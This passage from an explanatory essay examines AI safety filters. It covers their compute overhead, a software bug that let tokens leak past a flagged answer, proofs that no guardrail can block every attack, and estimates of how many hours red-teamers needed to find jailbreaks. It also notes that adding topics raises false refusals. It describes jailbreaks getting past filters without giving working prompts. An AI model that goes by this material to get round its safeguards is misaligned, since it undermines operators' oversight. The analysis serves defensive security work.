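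The factor of 40 compares the system with another filter, not with the language model it protects. Increasing the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead by half to account for the exchange classifier, then dividing by 40, gives an overhead of roughly 0.9%. This assumes the 2025 overhead also applies to the newer models, which it may not. Even so, the filter adds far less computation than raising a reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

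Filters that need little compute can't directly replace long reasoning, or the reverse, because reasoning helped most against injected instructions, while these filters block dangerous information. The filters' protection is also narrow. Anthropic's researchers tested them on weapons-related questions, so the results don't show how well they would work for fraud or malware. Sharma and colleagues can add topics by changing the list and retraining, but each new topic is another source of false refusals.

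The software around a filter can also fail. In the 2025 test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

### A proof about guardrails

The tests of filters could show only that nobody had found an attack in a given number of hours. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can rule out successful attacks. NIST, the US standards institute where he works, announced the proof in June 2026, after *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published it.

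The proof uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. Vassilev defines a checker $C(T,p)$ that returns 1 only if $T$ is true and $p$ is a valid proof of it. His main theorem states that for any such checker there is a truth $T$, concerning the prompts that a policy prohibits, for which

$$C(T,p)\neq 1\quad\text{for every } p.$$

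The argument has four steps.

1. Choose a large number $n$ and let $T$ be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many prohibited prompts, $T$ is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify $T$ for one of these prompts. A program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order until it found the verified case, and output that prompt.
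4. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. For large $n$, it is shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts $T$.

For example, if the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program takes about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program shorter than a million bits can output. The checker therefore can't verify $T$ for any prompt, even though $T$ is often true.

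Vassilev's proof shows that a checker can't establish every truth about prohibited prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy requires a further argument, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to determine this length to recognise that the prompt is harmful. The theorem also applies to the checker of a filter that blocks every prompt, even though that filter stops every attack.

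Vassilev's version for real systems has another difficulty, because a real model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, a huge table could list the right decision for each one. His practical point still holds, since nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt, but that limit is computational rather than logical.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a more direct result for guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a program. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. For the kinds of danger it considers, no algorithm can always tell which programs are dangerous, so no algorithmic guardrail can be both sound and complete. A guardrail that blocks a finite list of programs cannot be sound, because there are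 infinitely many dangerous programs.

This result allows a guardrail that never misses a dangerous program but sometimes blocks a safe one. It also doesn't establish how often mistakes must happen. It is consistent with a filter that has 0.05% false refusals and one serious failure in 100,000 attempts, and with much better or much worse filters.

### What an attack costs

Neither proof includes a method for finding a prompt that works or an estimate of how long the search will take. Vassilev therefore recommends treating security as an economic problem. In NIST's announcement, he says the goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. Operators would keep searching for weaknesses, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

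The tests of Anthropic's filters give some idea of how long it takes to find a successful attack. Against the separate prompt and answer filters, testers found four attacks that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These took an average of 27 hours to find, by their own estimates. Against the exchange classifier, testers found one, which took 100 hours, still less than three weeks of full-time work.

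The effort per user also depends on how many people can use a jailbreak. If one person spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 others, that is about six minutes per user. If the operator fixes the weakness after ten people have used it, it is ten hours each. Fast updates can therefore raise the effort per user even if the next weakness is just as easy to find. They help less if the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, or if one use is enough to do serious harm.

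Better tools can again reduce the effort an attack takes. Nobody in the paid test of the two-stage system found a jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert attackers outside that test found universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. An estimate of the effort based on one group of attackers may be too high for a more skilled group, and an operator has to measure it again as the attackers' tools and the filters change.
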